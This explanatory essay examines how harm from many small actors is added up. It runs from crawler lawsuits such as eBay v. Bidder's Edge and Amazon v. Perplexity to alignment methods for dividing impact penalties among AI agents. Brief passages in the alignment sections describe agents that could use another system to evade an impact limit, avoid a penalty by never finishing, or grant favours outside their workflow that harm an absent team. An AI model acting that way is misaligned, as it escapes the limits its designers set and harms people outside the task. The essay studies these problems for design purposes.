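Bidder's Edge was a company of 22 people whose website let buyers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. Judge Ronald Whyte's order in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (Whyte, 2000) describes how the two companies fell out. In April 1999 eBay let Bidder's Edge crawl its site for 90 days while they negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query the site only when one of its own users ran a search, which would have put less load on the servers. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl repeatedly and keep its own copy of the listings, so that it could search faster and alert users to changes. (An AI agent that looks up a price when its user asks for it works more like the method eBay preferred.)

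The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped listing eBay's auctions when eBay asked. It started again in November 1999, after learning that other sites were listing them. eBay then blocked 169 network addresses that it believed the crawler was using, and Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by sending its requests through other people's servers.

The crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, while eBay's users made about 10 million searches. eBay estimated that the crawler accounted for up to 1.53% of requests and 1.10% of data, and Bidder's Edge estimated no more than 1.11% and 0.70%.

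eBay could not show that this traffic had done any damage. It believed that its system had failed or slowed down at times when the crawler was running, but it could not match any outage to the crawler's activity. Its own witness knew of no users who had complained about slowdowns caused by such sites. eBay blamed the missing evidence on Bidder's Edge, which had wiped its server logs within days of the lawsuit. Bidder's Edge said the hardware had failed. Whyte thought the missing logs might count against Bidder's Edge, but he refused to presume harm because of them.

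eBay also claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months of crawling, by charging Bidder's Edge a share of the cost of its whole system in proportion to the traffic. Whyte found two faults in this. The figures assumed that the crawler had run at its peak rate throughout, and eBay had not shown that it spent any of the money because of Bidder's Edge. California law awards only the actual harm. Applied to the archive, eBay's method would charge each agent a ten-thousandth of what the server costs to run, while Whyte's would charge nothing as long as no requests failed and the agents added no other cost.

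eBay's lawyers compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check prices. Whyte replied that these robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, would not get in anyone's way and would be invisible. On those facts, he wrote, Bidder's Edge could fairly say that it posed no threat of irreparable harm.

The judge granted the injunction anyway, because of what he called "a much stronger argument". He reasoned that if Bidder's Edge could carry on, other auction sites would crawl eBay too, and together they would slow the system down, make it unavailable or destroy data. This is *predicted imitation*, the argument that a small burden from one actor counts as harm because others would do the same if it were allowed.

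Whyte used predicted imitation to establish the possibility of irreparable harm and to help establish the damage that the tort of trespass requires. His other reason for finding damage was that any use of eBay's capacity, however small, deprived eBay of that capacity. The California Supreme Court later rejected that reason in *Hamidi*, so the finding of damage now depends mostly on predicted imitation.

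The order barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy eBay's auction database without written permission. The company could still use information it gathered in other ways. Bidder's Edge had estimated that losing eBay's listings would reduce its value from $80 million to $70 million. Whyte required eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the injunction turned out to be wrong. The companies settled in 2001, before an appeals court ruled.

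### What 30 or 40 imitators would add

Three of eBay's experts addressed the effect of imitators. One asked what would happen if 30 or 40 companies with similar business models appeared. Whyte's order does not do the multiplication, but it is simple. With the lower estimate of the crawler's share and 30 companies, the extra load is

$$30 \times 1.11\% = 33.3\%$$

and with the higher estimate and 40 companies it is

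$$40 \times 1.53\% = 61.2\%$$

So the imitators would have added between a third and three-fifths to eBay's existing traffic. Whether that would have caused a failure depends on eBay's spare capacity, for which Whyte gives no figure. Servers that could handle twice their normal traffic would have had room for even 40 more crawlers, but a handful might have overloaded servers already close to their limit.

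The other two experts made different assumptions. One considered hundreds of users running similar crawlers. If each added 1% to the load, a hundred would double it. The third said that "only a few more such companies" would overwhelm eBay's system, but five more at 1.53% each would add less than 8% to the load. That prediction is plausible only if eBay had almost no spare capacity, in which case any busy day would have caused trouble.

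The legal test also helped eBay, because a plaintiff in California's federal courts with a strong case then needed to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The US Supreme Court replaced that standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) with today's requirement that such harm be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 5,000 agents will come to the archive, and otherwise only a few hundred will. That risk might have met the old test but would not meet the new one, even though the expected number of failures is one a second in both cases.

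### Register.com, Ticketmaster and Hamidi

In 2000, two other federal courts considered the prediction that others would imitate a defendant. In *Register.com v. Verio*, Register.com registered domain names, and Verio, which hosted and built websites, used a robot to search Register.com's database for new registrations that might lead to business. As the Supreme Court of California recounts, Register.com could not measure the burden on its system. It relied on a statement by one of its officers, who believed that every provider of internet services would do the same as Verio if the court allowed it. The court accepted this and found that Register.com had good reason to fear that a large number of robots would search its system. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2004.

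A court reached the opposite result in *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com*. Tickets.com had also used automated programs to collect information from a rival's site, but the court found that its use of Ticketmaster's computers was very small and did not interfere with Ticketmaster's business. The court distinguished eBay's case partly because it saw no sign in Ticketmaster's case of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray".

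When Intel relied on these decisions against Hamidi, the California Supreme Court read all three as requiring an actual or threatened effect on how the computers worked. Intel had not shown such an effect, or that other people were likely to copy Hamidi.

| Case | Burden at the time | Evidence of imitators | Trespass claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge | 1.11 to 1.53% of requests | Experts' opinions, and rivals already listing eBay's auctions | Likely to succeed |
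| Register.com v. Verio | Not measured | One officer's belief | Likely to succeed |
| Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com | Very small | None | Failed |
| Intel v. Hamidi | No measurable loss | None | Failed |

The existing burden was small or unmeasured in every case, so the evidence about imitators explains much of the difference in results. But *Hamidi* gives only limited support to arguments based on predicted imitation. The court described such an argument but found that it did not fit Intel's facts, so it did not have to decide whether a plaintiff in California can win on that argument alone.

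In a 2001 case, *Oyster Software v. Forms Processing*, a federal magistrate judge read the eBay ruling to mean that any unauthorised use of a computer is a trespass. The California court called this a mistake, because Whyte had also found that widespread copying would probably impair eBay's system.

### Whether one actor should answer for likely imitators

The obvious objection to predicted imitation is that it blames one company for things other companies have not done. Bidder's Edge had no control over other auction sites, and the injunction did not bind them unless they acted together with Bidder's Edge. Only the fear of a similar lawsuit would have stopped them from crawling eBay the next day.

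The best reply is that a court's decision in one case works as a rule for the next. Suppose Whyte had let Bidder's Edge continue because its share was only about 1%. The tenth crawler and the thirtieth could have made the same defence. eBay would have had to wait until its servers were overloaded and then sue whichever company came last, even though that company was doing no more than the first. Whyte wrote that California law does not make an owner wait for such a disaster.

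This reply doesn't settle which future actors to count. If each of eBay's more than 7 million registered users had run one more search a day, the number of searches would have risen by 70%. By the experts' arithmetic, 40 crawlers would have added less than that. Nobody would call a shopper's extra search a trespass, because eBay invited shoppers, whereas it had told Bidder's Edge to leave. So whether predicted imitation counts depends on permission as well as load, and the owner largely controls who has permission. eBay had licensed a few other sites to crawl it, and Whyte thought this was consistent with eBay's claim because the licences let it limit the total amount of crawling.

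The argument also supports an injunction better than it supports damages. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a forecast of what others will do is at least relevant. Damages compensate for harm that has already happened, and imitators who do not yet exist have not harmed the owner. If Bidder's Edge had paid for the load of 40 hypothetical companies, and those companies had later appeared and paid for their own load, eBay would have collected twice. An impact limit for an AI agent resembles an injunction in that it must work before the harm occurs. A designer could reasonably use a forecast of imitators to set the limit without holding any agent responsible for what the imitators do.

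A forecast that others will imitate the defendant still needs evidence, but the courts that accepted such forecasts did not require much. Register.com offered the opinion of its own officer, and eBay's experts mostly posed hypothetical questions. eBay's best evidence was the conduct of Bidder's Edge, which admitted that it kept crawling because other sites were listing eBay's auctions. Bidder's Edge was itself imitating those sites, with a commercial motive that other companies shared. Hamidi's motive was a grievance against one employer, so the court had little reason to expect many people to follow him.

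The forecast may be easier for AI agents. A developer that releases an agent knows roughly how many people use it, and the copies will tend to behave alike because they run the same software. If one copy decides that a request to the archive is harmless because its own share is tiny, thousands of others will probably decide the same. This makes their behaviour much less hypothetical than that of the companies eBay feared. The developer would still have to guess how many agents its competitors will send.

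### Adding losses under the CFAA

The $5,000 minimum raises the question in another form, because a plaintiff must identify losses that can be added together. A single defendant may break in many times, enter many computers or harm many people.

*In re DoubleClick* (2001) was a suit by internet users against an online advertising company that tracked which pages they visited using cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer. The users wanted to combine their losses. A federal court in New York held that they could add losses across victims and over time only if the losses came from a single act, and it treated access to each user's computer as a separate act. Because users could opt out at no cost, none had losses close to $5,000. On this reading, a company that causes $1 of loss on each of 10,000 computers, one at a time, may avoid liability, while someone who causes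 the same total loss by releasing a single virus could be liable.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the single-act requirement in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004). The two companies ran competing websites that matched truck drivers with loads. Getloaded repeatedly entered its rival's site, both by using customers' login details and by exploiting a security flaw. It argued that a single intrusion had to cause $5,000 of harm. The court found no such rule in the statute, and pointed out that under such a rule a hacker could escape liability by making thousands of intrusions that each caused just under $5,000 of harm.

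The reasoning in *Creative Computing* is more convincing, at least for repeated attacks on one victim. A rule that resets the total after each act gives people a reason to split their acts into smaller ones. An impact penalty that is calculated and rounded at each step has the same weakness.

*Creative Computing* did not settle how to treat losses on different people's computers. The CFAA now allows a plaintiff to count losses to more than one victim. But it lets only the federal government, in its own cases, add losses from a related course of conduct that affected other computers. This suggests that private plaintiffs have less freedom to combine losses across computers.

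Neither case added together the acts of unconnected defendants. The $5,000 minimum can be met by adding up the losses of several victims, but its wording does not provide for combining losses caused by strangers who each broke the law separately. Whether losses caused through AI agents are added together therefore depends largely on whether the law treats the company that runs the software, or each of its users, as the actor.

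### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to address that question under the CFAA when it decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

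In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet did not let customers add a product to an existing delivery, that it put their data at risk, and that it hid its identity. Most of Amazon's complaints were not about server load. Amazon sued in November 2025, and the trial court granted a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even where customers had let the Assistant into their own accounts. Amazon met the $5,000 minimum because, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports, it had spent well over that amount on its response, including employees' time building tools to detect and block Comet.

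The appeal turned on how the Assistant works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the process, which goes roughly as follows when a user asks it to find a product:

1. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers along with the user's instructions.
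3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and tell the Assistant.
4. The Assistant carries out the step on the page, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers determine how the Assistant navigates but never contact Amazon's servers, so the court held that Perplexity did not itself communicate with Amazon's computers. The court also rejected the idea that Perplexity gained access by using the Assistant as a tool. It reasoned that the user gains access to Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not gain access by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

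The Assistant could not be the one who enters either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The court treated the Assistant as a tool, however advanced it might be. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief on Perplexity's side, welcomed this reading. The court had credited EFF with the clearest description of the system.

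The judges had to distinguish *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an earlier case that seemed to help Amazon. The Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. That case was mainly about authorisation, and Ropes & Gray note that the court had assumed without much analysis that the company was the one gaining access. The judges also compared Comet with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the website.

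The rule of lenity also supported the result. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the defendant. So did the risk that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. The court reached the same conclusion under California's computer crime statute, which defines access more broadly but still depends on who gained or caused it. It also found that the remaining factors for an injunction favoured Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's concern that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

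Who "accesses" a website therefore depends on where the program runs. If Perplexity moved the browser onto its own servers and sent requests to Amazon from there, the main reason for the ruling would be gone, even if the user gave the same instructions, the Assistant made the same choices and Amazon received the same number of requests. The distinction may make sense in a law against hacking, which is about who breaks in. But it is a poor way to decide whose burdens to add together, because moving the browser doesn't change the load on Amazon.

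### What the ruling left open

The court said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which leaves trespass to chattels available if Amazon can show impairment. It said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with users. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) approved of the result but thought Perplexity might still face trouble on other grounds.

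In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones who gain access, Amazon might try to sue them instead. Goldman also cited *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy tickets in bulk. As Goldman understood it, the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. That case could mean that Amazon should win on another legal theory, or the new ruling could mean that Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers. Goldman expected courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and thought that a provider could do too much, though nobody yet knows where the limit is.

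Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Perplexity told the judges something untrue about its own servers. The ruling depended heavily on what those servers do, so a correction could matter a great deal.

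Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon's objections were again about permission and control. It told reporters that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see people's passwords.

### One operator or 6,000 users

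The ruling's reasoning suggests a consequence for aggregate burdens that the court did not discuss. Suppose a company runs agents on its own servers, sends them into a website without authorisation and causes $6,000 of loss in a year. Because the company is one actor, *Creative Computing* lets the website's owner add up the losses from all the visits, and the total passes the $5,000 minimum.

Now suppose 6,000 people run the same agent in their own browsers, and each causes $1 of loss. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, each user gains access separately and the developer does not gain access. The owner has lost the same $6,000, but each user's share is far below the $5,000 minimum. Unless a court finds some reason to treat the users as acting together, the owner may have no CFAA claim against anyone. The owner's difficulty is adding up many people's effects on one set of computers, whereas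 DoubleClick's rule made it hard to add up one company's effects on many computers.

Much of the owner's cost might be staff time spent building a tool to block the agent, as it was for Amazon. That cost would be nearly the same for one user as for 6,000, so the owner might argue that any one user caused all of it. However, the judge in the Ryanair case divided a similar cost by share of bookings. The owner could also allege a conspiracy, but thousands of strangers who use the same browser have not agreed to act together. It is also unclear whether the users broke the CFAA, because they may have had permission to enter their own accounts.

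Contract claims don't have to meet the $5,000 minimum, although they don't solve the problem of small shares. A website can sue a user for breaking its terms, but few owners would go to court over $1, so closing the user's account is a more realistic threat. Contract claims work better against a single operator that has agreed to the terms. In 2022, for example, LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that had scraped its site, agreed to a judgment that gave LinkedIn $500,000 and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

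The designer of an impact limit doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on this point. If each user's agent counts only the harm it causes, each total will be $1, but if the developer counts the harm from all copies together, the total will be $6,000. The second method suits Comet because every copy of the Assistant gets its instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity could count the pages it tells all its Assistants to open on a given site, even though the requests come from thousands of separate computers. It could not see what other companies' agents were doing to the same site.

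### Polluters and water users

Nuisance law has dealt for much longer with harm from many independent sources. In *Hillman v. Newington* (1880), the plaintiff had a right to water from a stream, and several people upstream were separately diverting some of it. No single diversion left the plaintiff short, but together they did. The California Supreme Court allowed one suit for an injunction against everyone diverting the water, reasoning that the wrong could not have occurred without their combined acts and that the law should treat them as acting jointly.

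Suppose a stream carries 100 units of water and the plaintiff is entitled to 60. If one farm upstream takes 10 units, 90 remain and the plaintiff has no grounds for complaint. If five farms take 10 each, only 50 remain. Looking at the farms one at a time doesn't reveal who caused the shortage, because the plaintiff would have exactly enough if any one of them stopped. If six farms took 10 each and one stopped, the plaintiff would still be 10 units short, just as the archive would still have failures if one of its 5,000 agents left.

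New York's courts took a similar approach to pollution in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, which began in 1904 and reached the state's highest court in 1906. The plaintiff owned land on a creek into which 26 mill and factory owners discharged waste. Each contributed only a little, and they had not coordinated, but the combined waste fouled the creek. The courts let the plaintiff seek an injunction against all 26 in one case. In separate suits, each owner could have argued that its own waste made little difference.

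In *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884), the State of California sued only one of the mining companies whose debris was filling its rivers. The company used jets of water to wash away hillsides and get at gold, and the debris flowed into the rivers. The California Supreme Court held that a court may stop those who contribute to a nuisance, whether they act together or separately, so the company could not defend itself by pointing to the other mines. The case is weaker authority than *Hillman* on contributions that are harmless on their own, because Gold Run itself discharged a great deal of debris.

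Prosser's treatise explains that a small contribution can become wrongful because what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what other people are doing. A little waste in a clean river may be acceptable, but the same amount is unreasonable when the river is already close to dangerous. This differs from predicted imitation because the other polluters are real. At the archive, the rule would not restrict the first agent but would apply once about 4,000 were present, without a forecast of how many more would come.

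The rule requires each actor to know something about the total. A mill owner could see and smell the creek, but an agent sending one request every 100 seconds may not know how many others are using the archive unless the archive tells it. Joining the defendants would also be much harder. Warren had to find 26 factories along one creek, whereas the archive would have to identify thousands of people behind agents that may look like ordinary browsers.

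Website owners cannot rely directly on these cases, because private nuisance protects the use of land and servers are movable property. Intel originally sued Hamidi for nuisance as well as trespass but dropped the nuisance claim. The cases also mainly concern injunctions. A court can order 26 factories to stop polluting without deciding how much each one owes, but it must decide that when the plaintiff seeks damages.

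The philosopher Joel Feinberg called injuries of this kind *accumulative harms* in *Harm to Others* (1984), a book about what conduct the criminal law may justifiably prohibit. Exhaust from a few cars harms nobody, but the combined exhaust of many cars makes people ill once it passes a certain level. Feinberg started from the principle that the state may prohibit conduct that harms others, and found that this principle alone was not enough to decide which drivers to stop. Banning every contribution would sacrifice a great deal of useful activity, but the damage would still happen if the state permitted every contribution that is harmless alone.

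Feinberg holds that someone must first decide how much pollution the air can take and how to allocate that amount, for instance by issuing permits. A driver who then exceeds the allocation does wrong, even if that driver's exhaust makes no noticeable difference. The courts in the water cases had part of such an allocation, because the plaintiff in *Hillman* had a right to a definite amount of water. The archive's readers have no comparable right to the 60 requests a second they normally use. Unless someone gives them one, each of the 5,000 agents has the defence that it took nothing belonging to anyone else.

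## Dividing a joint effect among many agents: the alignment methods

Most impact penalties compare the world with and without one agent's action. When thousands of agents share a server, that comparison can greatly overstate their combined harm or miss it altogether. Saisubramanian and colleagues surveyed the early research and found that it dealt with the side effects of single agents. They listed tracing a joint effect to the agent behind it as an open question.

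### Marginal effects at the archive

An agent's marginal effect is the difference it makes when everyone else acts as before. With 3,000 agents at the archive, each one's marginal effect on service is zero, which is correct because nobody is losing anything.

With 5,000 agents, 10 requests fail each second, or 9.99 if one agent leaves, so each agent's marginal effect is 0.01. Adding these up gives

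$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$$

which is five times the actual harm. The sum is too large because only the first 1,000 departures would help. After those, no requests would be failing and further departures would change nothing, but the calculation treats every agent as if it were the first to leave.

Now suppose the server crashes for everyone when demand exceeds 100. With 5,000 agents, the crash would happen even if any one of them left, so each agent's marginal effect is zero. But if there were only 4,001, any one departure would prevent the crash, so each agent's marginal effect would be the entire outage.

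| Agents | Failed requests a second | Sum of marginal effects | Outages | Sum of marginal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,001 | 0.01 | 40.01 | 1 | 4,001 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

The stepwise inaction baseline, which did best in the gridworlds, holds other agents' behaviour fixed in the same way. A penalty based on it would be zero during the outage, even if the designer had told the agent to count every reader's loss.

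Overcounting is less serious than missing the harm. An agent deciding whether to send one more request to a full server should consider the one extra failure it will cause, and a marginal penalty makes it do so. Overcounting matters if the archive wants compensation, because the archive would collect five times its loss. It also matters if all the agents run the same software, because all 5,000 might leave at once to avoid the penalty, find the server half empty and all come back.

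### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

Researchers who train teams of agents face a similar problem, which they call credit assignment: turning one score for the team into a separate score for each member. A *difference reward* compares the team's score with and without the member:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Here *G* is the team's score, *z* is what all the agents do, and *z*<sub>−i</sub> is the same situation without agent *i*. If the score is minus the number of failed requests, each of the 5,000 agents receives −10 − (−9.99) = −0.01. This is the marginal effect again, so adding it up across agents overcounts the failed requests, and it is zero in the outage.

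The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both errors. It imagines the agents arriving one at a time in a random order, notes how much harm each adds on arrival, and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ H(\text{before } i, \text{ plus } i) - H(\text{before } i) \right]$$

*H* is the harm that a group of agents does and *n* is the number of agents. At the archive, the first 4,000 arrivals add no failures and each of the last 1,000 adds 0.01 failures a second. Each agent has a one in five chance of being among the last 1,000, so its share is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 failures a second, and the 5,000 shares add up to exactly 10. In the outage case, only the 4,001st arrival does any harm. Each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that arrival, so its share is 1/5,000 of the outage.

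When the agents are identical, this method divides the harm equally. It is more useful when they differ. Suppose the archive has its usual spare capacity of 40 requests a second, and three crawlers arrive and together cause 30 failures a second.

| Crawler | Requests a second | Marginal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 8.3 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 8.3 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 13.3 |
| Total | 70 | 70 | 30 |

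Crawler C is assigned a larger share of the responsibility because it does more harm when it arrives second or third. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the Shapley value to agents that choose their actions partly at random. It proves that the resulting shares reflect each agent's contribution and that an agent's share never falls when its influence grows.

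The method's main practical drawback is the amount of calculation it requires. Each additional agent doubles the number of possible groups, and Rustagi and Saisubramanian say the method takes too much computation for problems with a few hundred agents. The calculation is easy for the archive because only the total load matters.

The designer also has to decide whom to include in the division. The figure of 0.002 is based on the assumption that people's 60 requests a second come first and that only agents are responsible for the excess. If people's requests are placed in the random order on equal terms with the agents' requests, the agents' share of the 10 failures drops to about 4.5 and people are responsible for the rest. The Shapley value can't determine which approach is right, so the designer needs a prior allocation of the kind that Feinberg called for.

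### RECON

Rustagi and Saisubramanian's own method for dividing a joint penalty among robots is cheaper. They call it RECON, short for "Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors", and it works in four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates a penalty for what the robots would do together. It uses a model of side effects that comes from the designers or from people's feedback.
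3. If the penalty exceeds the tolerance, a second component, the blame resolver, divides it among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again, with its task as the first priority and its share of the penalty as the second.

To divide the penalty, the resolver asks how much each robot could have reduced it alone. It considers only the robot's *counterfactual neighbours*. These are reachable situations that differ from the actual one only in features that both affect the harm and are under that robot's control. When warehouse robots block a corridor, for example, the resolver imagines one of them with a smaller shelf but leaves its position unchanged, because varying irrelevant details would distort the blame. The formula is

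$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^* + \epsilon + R - R_i^{\min}\right), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\, R$$

*R* is the joint penalty, *R*<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup> is the lowest penalty that robot *i* could have achieved alone, and *R*\* is the largest possible penalty. The constant ε, which is 0.0001 in the experiments, prevents division by zero. *B*<sub>i</sub> is robot *i*'s share of the blame.

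Suppose the joint penalty is 8 and the largest possible penalty is 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2 by taking a smaller shelf, and the other could not have reduced it at all. Their values of *b* are 8 and 5, so the first robot gets about 4.9 of the 8 points and the second gets about 3.1. Rustagi and Saisubramanian wanted robots that were already doing their best to receive less blame than others. The second robot does receive less, but the *R*\* term makes the shares more equal, so it still gets almost 40% of the blame for a penalty it couldn't reduce.

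For 5,000 identical agents at the archive, RECON gives each one 0.002 of the failed requests, the same as the Shapley value. In the outage case, no agent alone could have reduced the penalty, so *R* − *R*<sub>i</sub><sup>min</sup> is zero for all of them and their values of *b* are equal. If the outage costs $10,000, RECON charges each agent $2. This gives the agents a reason to change their plans, which a difference reward does not do in this case.

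Equal blame makes less sense when the agents send different amounts of traffic. If one crawler sending 5 requests a second replaces 500 of the agents, 4,500 small agents remain and total demand is still 110. Without the crawler, demand would be 105 and the outage would still happen, so RECON assigns the crawler the same $2.22 as every other agent. The Shapley value assigns it about $1,111, because it would trigger the outage in roughly 11% of the orders in which the agents could arrive. That percentage is close to the crawler's 10% share of the agents' traffic.

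Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings. Underwater robots carried chemical samples near coral, kitchen robots cooked near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors. With 25 robots, changing the plans of only the most blamed robots reduced the side effects considerably. When half the robots changed their plans, RECON consistently produced lower penalties than difference rewards across different numbers of robots. With 100 robots, the calculation took 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 minutes for the warehouse and almost three and a half hours for the kitchen.

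They also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. When the robots ignored side effects, they caused them in 40.3% of the states they passed through. The figure was 38.9% with difference rewards and 10.3% with a version of RECON that had learned to predict blame in unfamiliar situations. This extra learning matters because the original blame values cover only the robots' first plans, and their new plans can conflict in new ways.

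The experiments do not test a threshold like the archive's. Their penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, so the first few robots in a corridor add the most and the eleventh adds almost nothing, whereas the first 4,000 agents at the archive add nothing. RECON also assumes that no robot's progress depends on what the others do, but an agent at an overloaded server may fail because of other agents' requests.

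The largest obstacle is that RECON needs a central observer and cooperative robots. A warehouse company can watch all its robots and give them new penalties. The archive can watch its own server, but it doesn't control how thousands of strangers' agents plan. A user in a hurry also has little reason to choose an agent that accepts the blame.

### An agent that considers other people

If no central observer exists, a designer can try making each agent care about the others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other parties' rewards to the agent's own. When everyone acts at the same time and the agent knows what the others want, it maximises

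$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \alpha_i r_i$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is its own reward and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward of party *i*. The *caring coefficients*, α, set how much each party counts. If the agent is unsure what someone wants, it averages over the possibilities.

This is closer to what the archive needs than relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, because an agent that had finished with the archive would still have a reason not to crowd out other readers.

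In one experiment, two agents in a gridworld each had to make a box in a factory, but there was only one key. One agent followed a fixed routine while the other learned what to do.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
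| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and spares the second a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile if the first agent gives the second's points any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. By letting the other go first, it loses 8 more points and spares the other 8, so it does this only if it values the other's points more than its own. A small weight is enough to get almost all of the benefit here, because one agent's choice makes a large difference to one other agent.

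At the archive, consideration works less well. The method treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, so the agent sees only its marginal effect. In the outage case, even an agent that cared only about other readers would find that leaving doesn't help them. If harm consists of failed requests, the agent has a reason to leave, but so does every copy of it, including the 4,000 that the server could have handled.

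The warehouse researchers tried a modified version of this method on their two real robots. Side effects occurred in 46.8% of states, a worse result than when the robots ignored side effects. The researchers suggest that each robot became less careful because its share of the joint penalty was smaller.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot obtain realistic estimates of what others want, and that different parties' rewards may be on different scales. In the sequential form of their method, others act only after the agent has finished, so an agent can sometimes avoid a penalty for the mess it makes by never finishing.

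### Low-impact AI systems whose outputs combine

Armstrong and Levinstein considered combined effects from the opposite direction, asking how AI systems designed to have almost no impact could still do something important. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people need to aim a laser at it. A single low-impact system would not help, because saving the planet is a very large impact.

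They therefore imagine two systems, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob works out the vertical one. Alice cares only about what happens if Bob is switched off, when the laser would miss no matter what Alice does, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both give correct answers, and the laser hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if the systems can move around and see that the other is running, since each would be acting on an assumption it knows to be false.

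The same reasoning can also cause unintended harm. An agent at the archive that assumes all other agents are switched off will conclude that its own requests are harmless, because the server has spare capacity for 40 requests a second. If 5,000 agents reason this way, they overload the server.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact systems could together have a large impact. They suggest making each system indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but call this a "patch" for one problem, not a proof that no others remain. Indifference might stop one system from deliberately using another to evade its limit. It would not help the archive, where the agents do harm because each ignores the others.

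### Recent work on groups of language-model agents

The newest research on side effects among language-model agents mostly concerns harm from a single action. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes harming an absent team. Among the favours designed as traps, 43.9% caused such harm. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced this to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%.

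The study also tested automatic feedback about errors that appeared later. One version listed the files that agents had recently edited, and another identified the code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. However, it relies on finding a particular edit that caused the failure. In the archive's outage, removing any one agent would still leave the server down, so the same search would find nothing.

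*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that when organisations use each other's agents, investigators may have to reconstruct a long chain of actions from logs. It adds that some outcomes do not result from any single failure, because the behaviour appears only when the agents interact.

Another option is to leave the effect undivided. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained organisations of agents on one collective reward, and their joint performance improved with more training. However, the method gives the same credit to every part of an episode, which can run to millions of tokens, including parts that did not affect the result. It needed large batches of training data, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work alone for hundreds of agents or more. At the archive, each agent would receive the whole penalty for the outage whether it had sent one request or a thousand,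 so it would need many examples to learn which of its own actions mattered.

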